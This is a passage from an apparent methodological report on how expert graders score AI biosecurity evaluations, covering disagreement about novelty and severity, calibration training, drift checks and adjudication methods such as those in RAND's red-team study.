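Suppose an idea in a plan has appeared once before, in an obscure paper, and each of three graders has an independent 30% chance of knowing that paper. The chance that all three know it is 0.3³, or about 3%, and the chance that none does is 0.7³, or about 34%. In the remaining 63% of cases, the graders will disagree about whether the idea is new.

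When graders disagree about novelty, the majority is a poor guide, because a grader who can name an earlier paper is right no matter how many colleagues haven't heard of it. Asking graders to cite the closest precedent they know reveals these cases, and giving everyone the results of the same literature search prevents much of the disagreement. A panel drawn from one subfield may agree more, but only because its members have missed the same papers.

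Graders also need to know what an answer's novelty is measured against. OpenAI's 2024 study defined innovation as engineering novel approaches to a task, including solutions missing from the rubrics for accuracy and completeness. FUSE defined it as how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. These definitions can give opposite results. Measuring the colour of the orange juice with a phone camera could count as innovative under the first definition, because the rubric's author might not have thought of it, but not under the second, because a quick search would find plenty of people who had already used phones to measure colour.

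The FUSE scores show how this kind of uncertainty might affect a panel. The three experts' average innovation scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. The experts ranked the answers similarly but scored them at different levels. The rubric may have contributed to this difference, because all four harm criteria share the same short scale labels. A score of 10 means "textbook level" and 15 means "common knowledge". One expert could reasonably give 10 to an answer from a textbook, while another could give it 0 because it added nothing to public knowledge.

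The averages also suggest that the FUSE expert who gave the lowest harm scores overall was not strict on every criterion. If the study lists the experts in the same order throughout, this expert gave the highest innovation scores, nearly 6 points above the other two, but scored about 14 points below them on the other three criteria combined. Adding the overall difference of about 9 points to each of this expert's totals would correct the average but leave the scores for individual criteria wrong, so it is worth checking strictness separately for each criterion.

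OpenAI found consistently low innovation scores and suggested that participants had relied on well-known techniques because they knew these worked. As with lopsided pass/fail results, agreement on low scores wouldn't show whether the graders could recognise an innovative answer. An evaluator could test this by adding a few answers that specialists in a harmless field already regard as original, and checking whether the graders recognise their originality.

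EUREKA-Bench, an OpenAI test of whether AI models can develop new methods in computational biology, avoids part of this difficulty. According to the system card that Turner quotes, the test measures how accurately a model's method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. Accuracy can be measured without expert opinion, and a strange method that doesn't work can't earn a high score for performance. But separating the two doesn't make the novelty grade more reliable, because whoever assigns it still needs a definition of novelty and a good knowledge of the literature.

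### Lessons from peer review

Journals and funders ask experts to make similar judgements about whether long documents are sound, original and important. Scientists have studied these judgements for decades and usually find low agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a journal would need about eight reviewers per manuscript to reach a reliability of 0.8, but most use two or three.

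They also found that larger studies reported lower reliability. Small studies give erratic results, and if researchers are more likely to publish the encouraging ones, the published figures will be too high. The few figures available for biosecurity could be too high for the same reason, since they come from small panels.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and the reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality. This is probably partly because all the applications were good. The NIH had funded all of them, some only after the applicants revised their proposals, and an ICC falls when the items are alike.

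A narrow range of quality doesn't fully explain the findings, because the reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into numbers. Two reviewers could list a similar number of weaknesses and give quite different scores. In a biosecurity exercise, two graders might write nearly the same comments on a plan but score it 4 and 7. These graders need a rule for how many points to deduct for each kind of flaw, not more expertise.

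Experts may also give different scores because each is thinking about a different flaw. When experts in the oncogenesis study wrote free-text answers about a paper's methods or limitations, they seldom contradicted one another, but they picked out different points. If each had then given the paper a single score, the scores might have differed for this reason. Asking every grader to consider the same list of possible flaws would help, though it could also stop them from noticing a flaw that isn't on the list.

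*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) studied a task closer to grading AI plans. The researchers asked 79 specialists in language technology to review research ideas written by people or by an AI model, without knowing which was which. The reviewers gave the AI's ideas higher average scores for novelty, 5.64 against 4.84 on a 10-point scale. Yet they barely agreed about which individual ideas were good. When half of an idea's reviewers placed it in the top or bottom quarter, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

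Both results can be true, because an average over many ideas is more reliable than the score of any one. Low agreement on novelty may therefore be acceptable in an uplift study, but it isn't when experts are judging whether one particular plan contains a dangerous new idea.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with their novelty and excitement scores, but hardly at all with their feasibility scores. People who give one overall score decide for themselves which criteria matter, and they may ignore the one that matters most to whoever runs the evaluation.

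### Severity combines two different questions

Severity is how bad the harm would be. But people asked how "serious" or "dangerous" something is often also consider how likely it is, and they combine the two in different ways.

Suppose a laboratory manager asks three colleagues which of these accidents is more serious:

| Accident | Chance this year | Work lost | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
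| Someone leaves a freezer door open | 20% | 5 days | 1 day |
| A fire destroys the sample collection | 0.02% | 10,000 days | 2 days |

Three colleagues can agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about how serious the fire is compared with the freezer. One who thinks mainly about what is likely to happen considers the freezer more serious. Another, who multiplies the two numbers, considers the fire only twice as serious. A third, who thinks about the worst that could happen, considers the fire 2,000 times as serious.

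Experts are especially likely to disagree about the severity of biological risks because a scale from 0 to 10 has to cover everything from an accident that affects one person to an epidemic that affects millions. If one grader treats each step as a fixed number of extra casualties and another treats it as a tenfold increase, their scores will differ greatly in the middle of the scale. The rubric should give a range of consequences for each step so that graders don't have to invent one.

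Even the name of a criterion can mislead graders. The four parts of FUSE's harm score rate how complete, practical, accessible and original an answer is. None of them measures how many people the answer could hurt, so the total is closer to a measure of how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A grader who gave extra points because the topic was frightening would be scoring something the rubric doesn't cover.

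FUSE also multiplies each model's average harm score by the share of questions the model answered, and calls the result expected harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question, with an average score of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers but averaged 77.1 on the rest. Their expected harm is almost the same, at 69.6 and 69.0, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer answers and those answers were more harmful on average.

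Whether these risks are equal depends on how much severity each point represents. The FUSE researchers say that the multiplication is valid only if each extra point represents the same increase in severity and the four criteria deserve equal weight. If an answer that scores 80 is ten times as dangerous as one that scores 70, a few very dangerous answers could matter more than all the others combined, and an average would hide them.

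Specialists seem particularly useful for recognising answers that aren't dangerous. The AI judge's median harm score was about 32 points above the experts' average on answers that most of the FUSE experts called safe, but only 2 points above on answers that most called unsafe. The judge may have overrated the harm in answers that looked technical. A human grader without the right background could make the same mistake, and a test made up only of dangerous answers wouldn't reveal it.

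An evaluator can separate probability from consequence by fixing one and asking about the other. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute fixed the consequence at more than 100,000 deaths from a human-caused epidemic and asked experts for the annual probability. Experts could still disagree, but only about how likely that outcome was. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities.

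For a written plan, graders could estimate the chance that the specified person would succeed, and separately choose a range for the damage if that person did. The evaluator can then combine the answers with a published formula. The people who decide whether to release the model should also decide how much extra weight to give a rare catastrophe, because that is a question of values on which a virologist has no special authority.

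### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. Rewriting a rubric can clarify a vague rule, but missing knowledge calls for a better-qualified panel. The cause isn't clear from the scores alone, so each grader should also write down the main reason for a score, any assumption behind it, and how confident they are. They should do this before discussing the answer, because people tend to adjust their reasons after hearing someone else's.

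| Cause | Typical reasons | How to test it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rubric | Graders assume different people or resources, or read a word differently | State one interpretation and ask for new scores | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing expertise | A grader is guessing, or contradicts a well-documented fact | Show everyone the evidence, or ask a specialist in that subfield | Have someone else score that criterion |
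| Scientific uncertainty | Well-informed graders know the same evidence but expect different results | Ask what result would change their minds, and whether anyone has obtained it | Report the range of opinion |

All three can affect one answer. In the orange juice example, one grader may assume the juice was refrigerated all week while another assumes it stood on a shelf. The plan doesn't say, so the evaluator has to decide how to score missing conditions. A grader who thinks iodine doesn't react with vitamin C is mistaken about basic chemistry. But two chemists could understand the plan the same way and still disagree about whether counting drops is precise enough to detect a week's loss of vitamin C, and they would have to try it to find out.

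Starting with the rubric makes sense because that test is easy to run and an unclear question can hide the other causes of disagreement. The evaluator chooses the criterion with the largest disagreements, adjusts for any consistent differences in strictness between graders, clarifies the criterion's wording and asks the graders to score the same answers again independently.

Rescoring the most disputed answers with a reworded rubric can overstate how much the new wording helps. The largest disagreements are partly bad luck, such as a grader misreading a sentence, so they tend to shrink on a second scoring even if the rubric stays the same. The evaluator can measure this by rescoring a random half of the disputed answers with the old wording and the rest with the new. Suppose the average gap between graders starts at 4 points in both halves, then falls to 3 with the old wording and 1.5 with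 the new. The new wording accounts for only 1.5 points of the 2.5-point drop in its half, since the gap fell by 1 point without it.

If clarification doesn't help, the evaluator can check whether disagreement depends on expertise. When specialists in the relevant subfield give similar scores and the other experts' scores vary widely, the others probably lack knowledge that the question requires. This isn't proof, since specialists who trained together may share a mistake, so questions with a known answer are a better test.

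Unpublished experiments are a good source of such questions because nobody can look up the results. For Bio-Probe, an internal test that Turner also describes, OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics and asked AI models to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. An evaluator could ask human graders similar, harmless questions. With only 21 questions, a grader who got 14 right would have a success rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 83%, so the test could identify a very poor grader but not rank several good ones.

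Real scientific uncertainty is best considered last, after the evaluator has dealt with the other two explanations. It is also the most flattering explanation, since it means that neither the rubric nor the experts are at fault. The disagreement is more likely to be scientific if the graders can describe an experiment whose result they would all accept. If they can't, they may still be disagreeing about what the terms mean.

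An evaluator should also inspect a few answers on which all the experts agree. Reviewing only disagreements among experts would have missed two cases in the oncogenesis study, in which all three experts said that a paper met a criterion but an AI model rated it as not meeting it. The researchers found the models' reasoning valid and thought that the models had applied the written definition more strictly than the experts had. The experts may have shared a sensible interpretation that was missing from the rubric, or they may all have been too lenient.

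### When disagreement is worth keeping

Disagreement caused by an unclear rubric gives no information about how dangerous a plan is, so there is no reason to preserve it. But when well-informed experts understand the question in the same way and still disagree, their disagreement is part of the answer, and removing it makes the result look more certain than the science is.

Suppose three experts estimate that a plan has a 10%, 15% and 70% chance of working. The majority view is that it would probably fail, and the median estimate is 15%. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance is the average of the three, about 32%. When failure to act could lead to a catastrophe, the difference between 15% and 32% matters, and so does the reason for the 70% estimate. The third expert may have overlooked a fatal flaw or may be the only one who saw a way around it.

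The evaluator should keep each expert's estimate together with the reasons for it. If someone later runs a relevant experiment, the next panel can see whose reasoning was right and start from there.

Graders from different professions may also disagree because they are judging different things. If a biologist considers a plan technically sound but a security specialist thinks nobody could carry it out unnoticed, their separate scores show where the plan is weak, which helps anyone trying to prevent it.

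## Training and calibrating graders before scoring

Training graders before they start can prevent some disagreement. The usual method is a calibration session, in which graders score sample answers, compare results and agree on how to read the rubric. Getting graders to agree on new answers is harder than getting them to agree on the ones they have just discussed, and making their scores more accurate is harder still.

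### Running a calibration session

The evaluator first chooses sample answers from across the scale. If most answers are poor, a random sample may contain none that deserve a high score. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) describes how training essays were chosen for a school writing test in the US state of Georgia. Four experts separately scored about 175 essays from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They then picked 18 training essays for each criterion, covering every score and excluding any essay on which the experts had split evenly.

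Discarding disputed essays keeps the training clear, but graders also need practice on doubtful answers. Among the essays that the experts kept, a rater who had trained alone had about a 79% chance of matching the experts' score for ideas when all four experts had agreed, and a 63% chance when one had dissented. It therefore makes sense to include a few borderline answers and tell graders afterwards that the experts disagreed about them.

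Graders then score the samples alone and hand in their scores and reasons before they see anyone else's, because knowing the "right" score in advance seems to make people read less carefully. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of how examiners learn to mark practical exams in medicine and related professions. In one of these studies, examiners engaged less with a recorded performance if they already knew the expert panel's score.

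Once everyone has finished scoring, the evaluator reveals all the scores together, criterion by criterion, and the group discusses the largest gaps first. The highest and lowest scorers each point to the passage that decided their score. If they read a word in the rubric differently, the group rewrites it. If they disagree about the science, rewording the rubric won't help, and whoever leads the session shouldn't press them to agree.

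Finally, the graders again work alone, using the amended rubric to score a new batch of answers. If they still disagree too much, they discuss those answers, amend the rubric again and score another new batch. The evaluator therefore needs to set aside several batches before the first session.

### Revising the question as well as the rubric

Grading problems sometimes come from the question itself. At the UK AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually revise each question and its grading guidance together, over two or three rounds. In each round, people or AI systems answer the draft questions, and the team then reviews and refines both the questions and the guidance. When an answer is hard to grade, they take it as a sign that the guidance needs updating.

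In one of their examples, the guidance requires at least two items from a list of five, so the question has to ask for two. Otherwise, one grader may fail an answer that gives a single excellent item, while another passes it because the question never asked for more. The opposite mistake is to ask only for a name but fill the guidance with background, which may lead an automated grader to mark down an answer that gives just the name.

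Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. They give this range while discussing how well automated graders agree with experts, so it isn't evidence of how well the experts agree with each other. They give no figure from before the revisions, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds helped.

### A vague criterion, rewritten

In an invented example, an AI model has written many answers to the question "How would you find out whether beans grow faster with rainwater or tap water?" The rubric has one criterion, "The plan makes a fair comparison." Two graders mark 20 of the answers pass or fail and agree on only 12.

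The discussion shows why. Grader A passed any plan that gave every plant the same amount of water. Grader B also wanted several plants in each group, because a single bean may be a dud, but didn't mind small differences in watering. They rewrite the criterion:

"The plan passes if it uses at least five plants for each kind of water, gives every plant the same amount, and keeps all the plants in the same place. Otherwise, it fails."

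They mark the original 20 answers again, and then 50 new ones.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording, 20 answers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 0.23 |
| New wording, same 20 answers | 7 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 0.89 |
| New wording, 50 fresh answers | 18 | 22 | 6 | 4 | 80% | 0.60 |

Reporting the 0.89 as the study's reliability would be misleading, because the graders wrote the new rule to settle these answers and remember what they decided about them. The 0.60 is the better estimate of how they will perform on the rest, because nobody had discussed those 50 answers.

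In *Does group size matter during collaborative skills learning*, a study of ultrasound training, four specialists individually scored seven pilot recordings and met in pairs to discuss inconsistencies. The researchers left those recordings out of the analysis.

Even the improvement from 0.23 to 0.60 may be partly due to chance, because with so few answers the margin of error is about 0.4 for the first figure and about 0.2 for the second.

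Suppose most of the ten remaining disagreements concern plans that call for "several plants". The graders could add a rule that "several" doesn't count as five, but they would need another fresh batch to find out how much the rule helps.

The new criterion is easier to apply than the old one, but it isn't obviously a better test of a plan. A careful comparison with four plants in each group would fail, while a plan that lines up ten plants on one windowsill with all the rainwater plants at the sunny end would pass. The evaluator should check a clearer rule against a few answers whose quality isn't in doubt before adopting it.

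### Anchor answers and decision rules

Graders forget what they agreed on in a meeting, so the evaluator should give them a written record. The most useful part is a set of anchor answers, which are sample answers with an agreed score and a short explanation of the score. Graders compare new answers with these anchors.

In Raczynski's study, each training essay came with a brief note explaining why it illustrated its score. Some essays had labels such as "2+", which meant that three experts had scored the essay 2 and one had scored it 3. These borderline essays help graders see where one score ends and the next begins, which a typical example of each score can't show.

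Anchors for biosecurity plans raise a security problem, because an anchor for the top score is a good plan with an expert's explanation of why it is good. Graders can learn most of the rubric from harmless anchors. Any sensitive anchors need at least as much protection as the answers the graders score.

Graders also need written decision rules for recurring cases. The instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen publish for an automated grader contain several that would also suit human graders. The grader must treat the guidance as exhaustive, bring in no outside information, and accept synonyms. It records a refusal if an answer seems reluctant and offers a safer alternative, or whenever it is unsure.

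A rule that records hesitant, wrong answers as refusals can change the results as well as the agreement between graders. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often compare the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. Recording a wrong answer as a refusal removes it from the second calculation, which makes the model look more accurate on the questions it attempted. The rule is still sensible, but anyone comparing two models has to apply it to both.

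New cases will turn up after scoring begins. When the evaluator rules on one, every grader should receive the ruling in writing the same day, and someone should check whether it changes any scores already given. Otherwise, two identical answers could get different scores because one was graded before the ruling.

### Checking for drift

Graders may become stricter after reading 20 good plans in a row, or more lenient when they are tired. If they score the AI group's plans last in an uplift study, this shift will look like an effect of the AI. Mixing plans from both groups throughout the scoring period prevents most of this bias, and having graders score some answers again later shows whether their standards have drifted.

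An evaluator can check whether a grader's standards have shifted by slipping some answers back into the grader's pile without marking them as repeats. Suppose a grader scores ten plans on a 100-point scale in the first week and scores the same ten again in the third. The second scores are 6 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin of error on the average drop is about 3.6 points, so the grader has probably become stricter. The standard deviation also shows how much the grader's score for the same plan varies from one occasion to the next.

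When graders rescore a plan to check for drift in their standards, they may recognise a long and unusual one and repeat their old score, which would hide any drift. Leaving a long gap and choosing unremarkable plans helps prevent this. Rescoring also gives little evidence of whether a grader's standards were right to begin with.

Check answers, which outside experts have already scored, can reveal drift, even when a whole panel drifts together. The raters in Raczynski's study had each scored at least 480 check essays on an earlier writing test, and matched the experts' score exactly about 65% of the time. Few biosecurity exercises could include 480 check answers, but even 10 or 20 spread through the work would reveal a large change in scoring.

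RAND's pilot with non-expert graders used neither attention checks nor planted answers, according to Dev and colleagues. The research assistants who marked the 48 BioTAQ answers also saw them in a fixed order, as the original experts had. Nobody could therefore tell from the scores whether the assistants' standards changed between the first answer and the last. The grading took four hours, so any change may well have been small, but an exercise that lasts weeks needs a check for changing standards.

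### Does training work?

The best evidence on training graders comes from research on how managers rate employees. It favours frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what each level of performance looks like, rate examples and compare their ratings with reference scores. A calibration session is a version of this training.

Raczynski describes an early experiment in which Pulakos, in 1984, randomly assigned 108 undergraduates to frame-of-reference training, training in avoiding suspicious patterns of scores, both, or neither. The sessions lasted 75 minutes. The students then rated recordings of managers, and Pulakos compared their ratings with an expert panel's. Students with only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those trained only to avoid suspicious patterns were the least accurate, behind even the students with no training.

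Later reviews support the first result. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined 29 studies, and Raczynski describes the effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy in that review as large. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) confirmed the benefit with more than four times as many studies. In the 2012 review, training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which is how well raters rank people on each criterion.

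McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, examined which part of the training matters. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, especially when they received feedback on their practice ratings. A lecture on the rubric is therefore a poor substitute for having graders score example answers.

Results from medicine are much weaker. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 controlled studies of doctors who assess trainees. None of the four studies of technical skills found a benefit, and only four of the ten studies of other skills did. Many of the 14 studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. In one trial with 44 surgeons, those with longer training matched the experts' scores 88% of the time, compared with 80% after a shorter version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study that Vergis and colleagues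 rated most highly found a benefit. It gave doctors a four-day workshop, and their agreement was still better eight months later.

The largest recent trial, which Thampy and colleagues summarise, involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, the trained group watched an excellent and a borderline performance, saw the reference scores with explanations, and discussed them. The trained and control groups then scored two new performances. Training had no effect on overall accuracy, the trial's main outcome, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and brought the most extreme examiners closer to the rest. These secondary results are less certain, but they concern the cases where an evaluator most needs help.

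Uncontrolled studies can make training look far more effective. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after raters were trained. Comparing the same raters before and after training can't separate the effect of training from the effect of practice with a new form.

Training can also shift everyone's scores. In several of the studies that Thampy and colleagues review, trained examiners marked more strictly than untrained ones. In one, 21 doctors scored recorded examinations, and those trained in a 90-minute session became stricter but no more accurate. If an evaluator trains graders for a new AI model, their scores aren't directly comparable with those an untrained panel gave the previous model. If training made the graders stricter, the new model would look less capable than it is. Having the trained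 panel rescore some of the previous model's answers would solve this.

Graders don't always need to train as a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to train either in groups or at their own pace, with two individual trainer meetings. The 62 who finished then scored 50 new essays, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. The study could easily have missed a small difference, and it had no untrained group. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who can't gather five specialists for group training can use written examples and short individual calls.

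### How far this carries over to biosecurity

RAND's two pilots don't directly test the effect of training, because the graders and the material also differed. Dev and colleagues had research assistants mark the BioTAQ answers without any training. They also had three administrative assistants grade school essays after completing an eight-question module, in which they scored an essay and then saw the reference score. Each arrangement copied the conditions under which experts had originally graded that material.

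The essay graders' scores differed from the experts' by 16% of the scale on average, compared with 19% for the biology graders. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the essay graders gave one overall score from 1 to 6, while the biology graders checked technical answers against a list of items. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it provides almost no evidence about training. A fair test would be to give the module to a random half of the biology graders.

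Biosecurity specialists probably have less to gain from training than Pulakos's undergraduates. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers who had not yet been trained or seen the rubric scored a language test about as consistently as working examiners. Training still improved the teachers' agreement with one another and with reference scores. Thampy and colleagues describe a trial of 36 physical therapists in which training improved accuracy for at least a month, but not among those who were already accurate.

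Biosecurity specialists may know their science well but have little experience scoring answers. Training is most likely to help with scoring decisions, such as how many points to deduct for a missing step or which reader to have in mind. It is unlikely to help them judge whether an untested method would work.

Most of this research defines accuracy as agreement with an expert panel. This is reasonable for school essays, where the panel wrote the rubric and knows what it wants. But whether a biological plan would succeed is a matter of fact, and an expert panel can be wrong about it. Evidence that training brings graders closer to a panel is therefore only indirect evidence that it would make biosecurity scores more accurate.

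### When training produces the agreement

Critics can object that calibration teaches graders the session leader's opinion. Suppose the leader is a well-known virologist who thinks a certain kind of plan would work, and two junior graders doubt it. After an hour of discussion, the junior graders may give such plans the leader's score. The ICC would then rise, but the data would no longer show their doubts, even if those doubts were correct.

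McCusker and Hauenstein found that training content meant to improve accuracy made raters agree more but did not itself make them more accurate. A grader can also learn to give a plan a 7 without understanding why it deserves one. Thampy and colleagues point out that trainers rarely decide whether they want examiners to give the same scores or to share the same reasoning.

Some programmes go further and train graders until their scores match a reference set. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, a panel agreed on scores for 24 recordings, and trainers worked with nine anaesthetists until their ratings matched the panel's exactly on one measure and within one point on another. This is a good way to teach a settled standard. But graders agree afterwards partly because they had to match the panel to qualify, and they also learn any mistakes the panel made.

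The easiest safeguard is to keep the scores graders gave before any discussion. If scores ranged from 2 to 8 before the session and from 6 to 7 afterwards, a reader can see how much of the agreement came from the session and look up the dissenters' reasons. The session leader can also speak last. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* proposes "bottom-up" training centred on the raters, as an alternative to teaching them a fixed set of descriptions.

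Anchors scored outside the panel make it harder for one person's view to dominate. Outside experts can set the scores, but the best anchors are harmless plans that somebody has already carried out, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the panel's leader gives a high score to a plan that failed, the group has good reason to question the leader's judgement.

The most informative check is a second panel that uses the same rubric and anchors but has a different leader and no contact with the first panel. Suppose both panels score the same 30 plans. The three graders in one panel average 61, 62 and 63 out of 100, and those in the other average 50, 51 and 52. Within each panel the graders appear almost equally strict, yet the panels differ by 11 points, which neither could have discovered alone. The rubric evidently omits something important, and each panel has filled the gap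 in its own way.

Few evaluators can find enough specialists for two full panels. Two or three people who missed the calibration session could instead score 30 of the plans using only the written materials. If their scores match the main panel's, the panel's agreement comes mostly from the written rubric rather than the session. If the scores differ, the evaluator should compare both groups' reasons before assuming that the people who missed the session are wrong.

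## Resolving disagreements after scoring

Graders who have trained together will still score some answers differently, but whoever acts on the scores usually needs a single number for each answer. Adjudication is any procedure that turns conflicting independent scores into one final score. The evaluator can combine the scores arithmetically, bring in another grader, or ask the graders to discuss their scores.

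| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the scores | Uses every grader's opinion | One careless score can shift the result |
| Median | Take the middle score | Resists a careless score | Ignores a lone grader who is right |
| Third grader | Ask another grader when two scores differ by more than a set margin | Saves expert time | Misses mistakes that the first two graders share |
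| Consensus | Graders discuss the answer until they agree on a score | Catches oversights | The most forceful grader can win |
| Delphi | Graders score alone, hold a structured discussion, then rescore alone | Shares information without requiring agreement | Takes a lot of expert time |

### Averages and extra graders

Suppose an AI model writes a plan for testing whether sugar makes cut tulips last longer, and three graders give it 8, 7 and 2 out of 10. The mean is 5.7 and the median is 7. The grader who gave the 2 may have noticed that the plan changes the water in only one of the two vases, which would ruin the comparison. In that case, the median discards the best-informed score. But if that grader misread the plan, the median is the better choice. Someone has to read the graders' written reasons to find out whether the low score was justified.

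When disagreements are mostly small and random, the mean of the graders' scores is more precise than the median. If their errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is only slightly more precise than the mean of two.

Using a third grader only when the first two differ by more than a set margin takes less work than having three people score everything, but how much less depends on the margin. Suppose the differences between the first two graders' scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 150 plans, about 48 would need a third grader with a margin of 10 points, 20 with a margin of 15, and 7 with a margin of 20.

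A fixed margin can also miss the disagreements that matter most. If the pass mark is 60, scores of 75 and 90 both pass, but scores of 58 and 62 lead to opposite verdicts. An evaluator with a pass mark should therefore also call in the third grader whenever the first two scores fall on opposite sides of it. The third grader shouldn't see the earlier scores, so that their judgment stays independent.

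Averaging the two closest of three scores and dropping the other makes agreement look better than it is. If three people picked scores between 0 and 100 at random, any two of them would differ by 33 points on average, while the closest two would differ by only 12.5.

### Discussion and the Delphi method

A colleague can point out a page of the plan that a grader overlooked, which no formula can do. Grant reviewers surveyed for *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) generally thought that discussion clarified differences of opinion, though some complained of uneven focus and limited participation by panel members who hadn't been assigned the application.

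The two BioDisclose graders settled their disagreements together. This is fairly easy when graders disagree about whether an answer contains a particular detail, but harder when they disagree about whether a plan would work. In that case, a grader who remains unconvinced has to either concede or prolong the meeting.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, avoids this problem. Experts score alone, learn what the others think and why, and then score alone again. Nobody has to agree, and the evaluator averages the final scores. In the classic version, the experts are anonymous and never meet.

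### RAND's 2024 red-team study

RAND used a face-to-face version of Delphi in one of the best-known studies of AI and biological attacks, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest). Fifteen teams played attackers, and each had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three, of which four had only the internet and eight also had one of two AI models. Three extra teams, with different mixes of experience, also had an AI model.

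The panel's four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility, and its four security experts scored operational feasibility, both from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the two average scores and took the square root, which they called viability. This penalises plans that score much lower on one measure than the other. A plan with average scores of 5 and 1 has a viability of about 2.2, compared with 3 for a plan that averages 3 on both.

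The experts first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning first, followed by the expert who had given the highest. The others then added any new points, and everyone submitted a final score.

Plans from the eight AI-assisted teams had an average viability of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the four internet-only teams. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the study could detect only differences of about 1 point or more. The result applies only to the AI models of summer 2023, not to current ones.

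Mouton and colleagues give no agreement coefficient and no measure of the spread of scores, before or after the discussion. They say only that the experts generally agreed on most plans from the start and that their scores changed modestly. Readers therefore can't tell how far apart the scores were at first or how much closer they were after the discussion.

Adjudication lowered scores by a reported average of more than 0.50, over twice the difference between the AI-assisted and internet-only plans. All 12 plans in the main comparison went through the same process, so an equal drop for every plan would have left that difference almost unchanged.

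The drop is still informative, because it means that the experts with high scores must have lowered them by more in total than those with low scores raised theirs. If the experts had all moved to the average, it would not have changed. For example, four experts with scores of 3, 5, 6 and 6 would all end up at 5, which was already their average.

They may have been right to do so. A single flaw can make a plan fail, so an expert who finds one should be able to persuade three who missed it. But the order of speaking may also have influenced them, since the harshest critic always went first. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* similarly found that discussion often worsened the scores reviewers had given grant applications before the meeting, whether the panel met in person or by teleconference.

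### The plan that skipped adjudication

One of RAND's extra teams, whose members had a lot of experience with AI models, started and finished later than the others. Only two biology experts and two security experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion. The plan had the highest viability score, 5.24, compared with 5.11 for the best plan that went through the discussion.

The late plan scored 5.50 for biology and 5.00 for security. If discussion had lowered each score by 0.50, its viability would have been √(5.00 × 4.50) = 4.74, and it would have come second. A drop of only 0.14 in each score would have been enough to move it out of first place.

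This is only an illustration, because RAND's figure of 0.50 is for assessment scores while the ranking uses the combined score, and an average drop over 14 plans may not apply to a fifteenth. The late plan would still have ranked well above most of the others. Mouton and colleagues also attribute the team's success to its reading of published research, not to its AI model, so a lower rank wouldn't have changed their conclusion about AI.

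In another study, the same mismatch could determine whether a plan crosses a threshold. An evaluator who can't put every plan through the same process should compare the scores given before the discussion, ideally by the same graders.

To save time, Mouton and colleagues at RAND propose that future panels discuss in depth only the plans with major scoring discrepancies. But if discussion tends to lower scores, undisputed plans will keep their higher scores, which could bias comparisons between groups. Suppose discussion lowers a plan's score by half a point, and the experts disagree about 40% of the AI-assisted plans but only 20% of the others. Selective discussion would then lower the AI group's average by 0.1 points relative to the other group's, even if the plans were equally good. Panels could estimate the shift by also discussing a random sample of the undisputed plans.

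### Does discussion make scores more reliable?

Discussion nearly always increases agreement among the raters who take part. It makes their scores more reliable only if another panel would reach similar scores after its own discussion.

In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues tested this with recreated NIH panels. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and gave the panels an overlapping set of 25 cancer research applications. Before each panel met, three assigned reviewers scored each of its applications from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, the assigned reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored in private. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

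| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
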